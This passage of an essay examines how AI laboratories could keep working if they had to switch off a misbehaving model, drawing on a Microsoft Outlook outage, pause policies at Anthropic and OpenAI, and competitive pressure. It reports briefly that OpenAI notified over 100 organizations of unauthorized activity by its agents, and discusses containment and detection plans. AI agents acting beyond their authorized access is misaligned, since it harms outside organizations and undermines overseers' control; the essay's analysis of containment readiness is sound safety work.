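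Undoing the most recent change, a common way to deal with a failure, wasn't enough to end Microsoft's Outlook outage because the underlying fault was months old. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that recovery took longer because Microsoft first had to identify the defect, then restart the servers both before and after applying the fix. In the early hours, the company had wrongly announced that service was fully restored.

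Microsoft had also been reducing its staff. Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going*, reports that the company offered buyouts to 7 percent of its workforce in May, cut 2 percent in July and made further offers to 27 percent in October. He concludes that it is impossible to say whether the missing employees could have shortened the outage. Many people who received an offer may also still have been working there.

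While AI is available, it can reduce the harm from comprehension debt, because an agent can read thousands of lines of unfamiliar code much faster than a person can. OpenAI says its researchers find agents excellent at troubleshooting the company's infrastructure. In a containment, though, the engineers would lose that help just when they had to understand code the agents had written.

### Stopping while rivals carry on

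Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

That is a serious argument about whether to build the next, more powerful model, but a much weaker reason to keep running a model that has already misbehaved, because a rival's progress doesn't make that model safer. Anthropic's actions fit this distinction. In August it stopped particular evaluations and training environments that worried it, even though it had dropped the broader promise six months earlier.

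Competition can make any pause shorter or narrower. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as openly diverging in August, when both were preparing to go public. OpenAI had slowed down, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would need no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The heads of both companies have since called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times. A shared slowdown would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. A laboratory that pauses alone bears the whole delay, while much of the harm from an uncontained model falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face.

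### The work a laboratory could not put off

Most AI research can wait. Starting a training run a month late doesn't leave anyone without a home, so by the tests that apply to the insurer's bicycle claims, a laboratory has little need to keep research going without AI. At a minimum, it must find out what the model did, close the route it used, warn the people affected, and either keep customers' services running or shut them down in an orderly way. Even this can be a lot of work. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, as part of a review it began in July.

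It would also need a way to coordinate the work. The Microsoft outage affected both Anthropic and OpenAI, which use Microsoft's services, so a team that planned to investigate by hand and coordinate by email could have lost its email as well as its agents.

OpenAI's four posts from July to early September explain in detail how the company will detect and stop a misbehaving model. None of them contains a plan for doing the remaining work without agents. A company may have good security reasons for keeping such a plan private, but outsiders then cannot tell whether it exists. A laboratory could test itself with an incident it has already solved. With every agent switched off, engineers who had not worked on the case would get the original logs and try to work out what the model had done and how to stop it. The laboratory could then compare their answer with the known one and record how many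 days they took.
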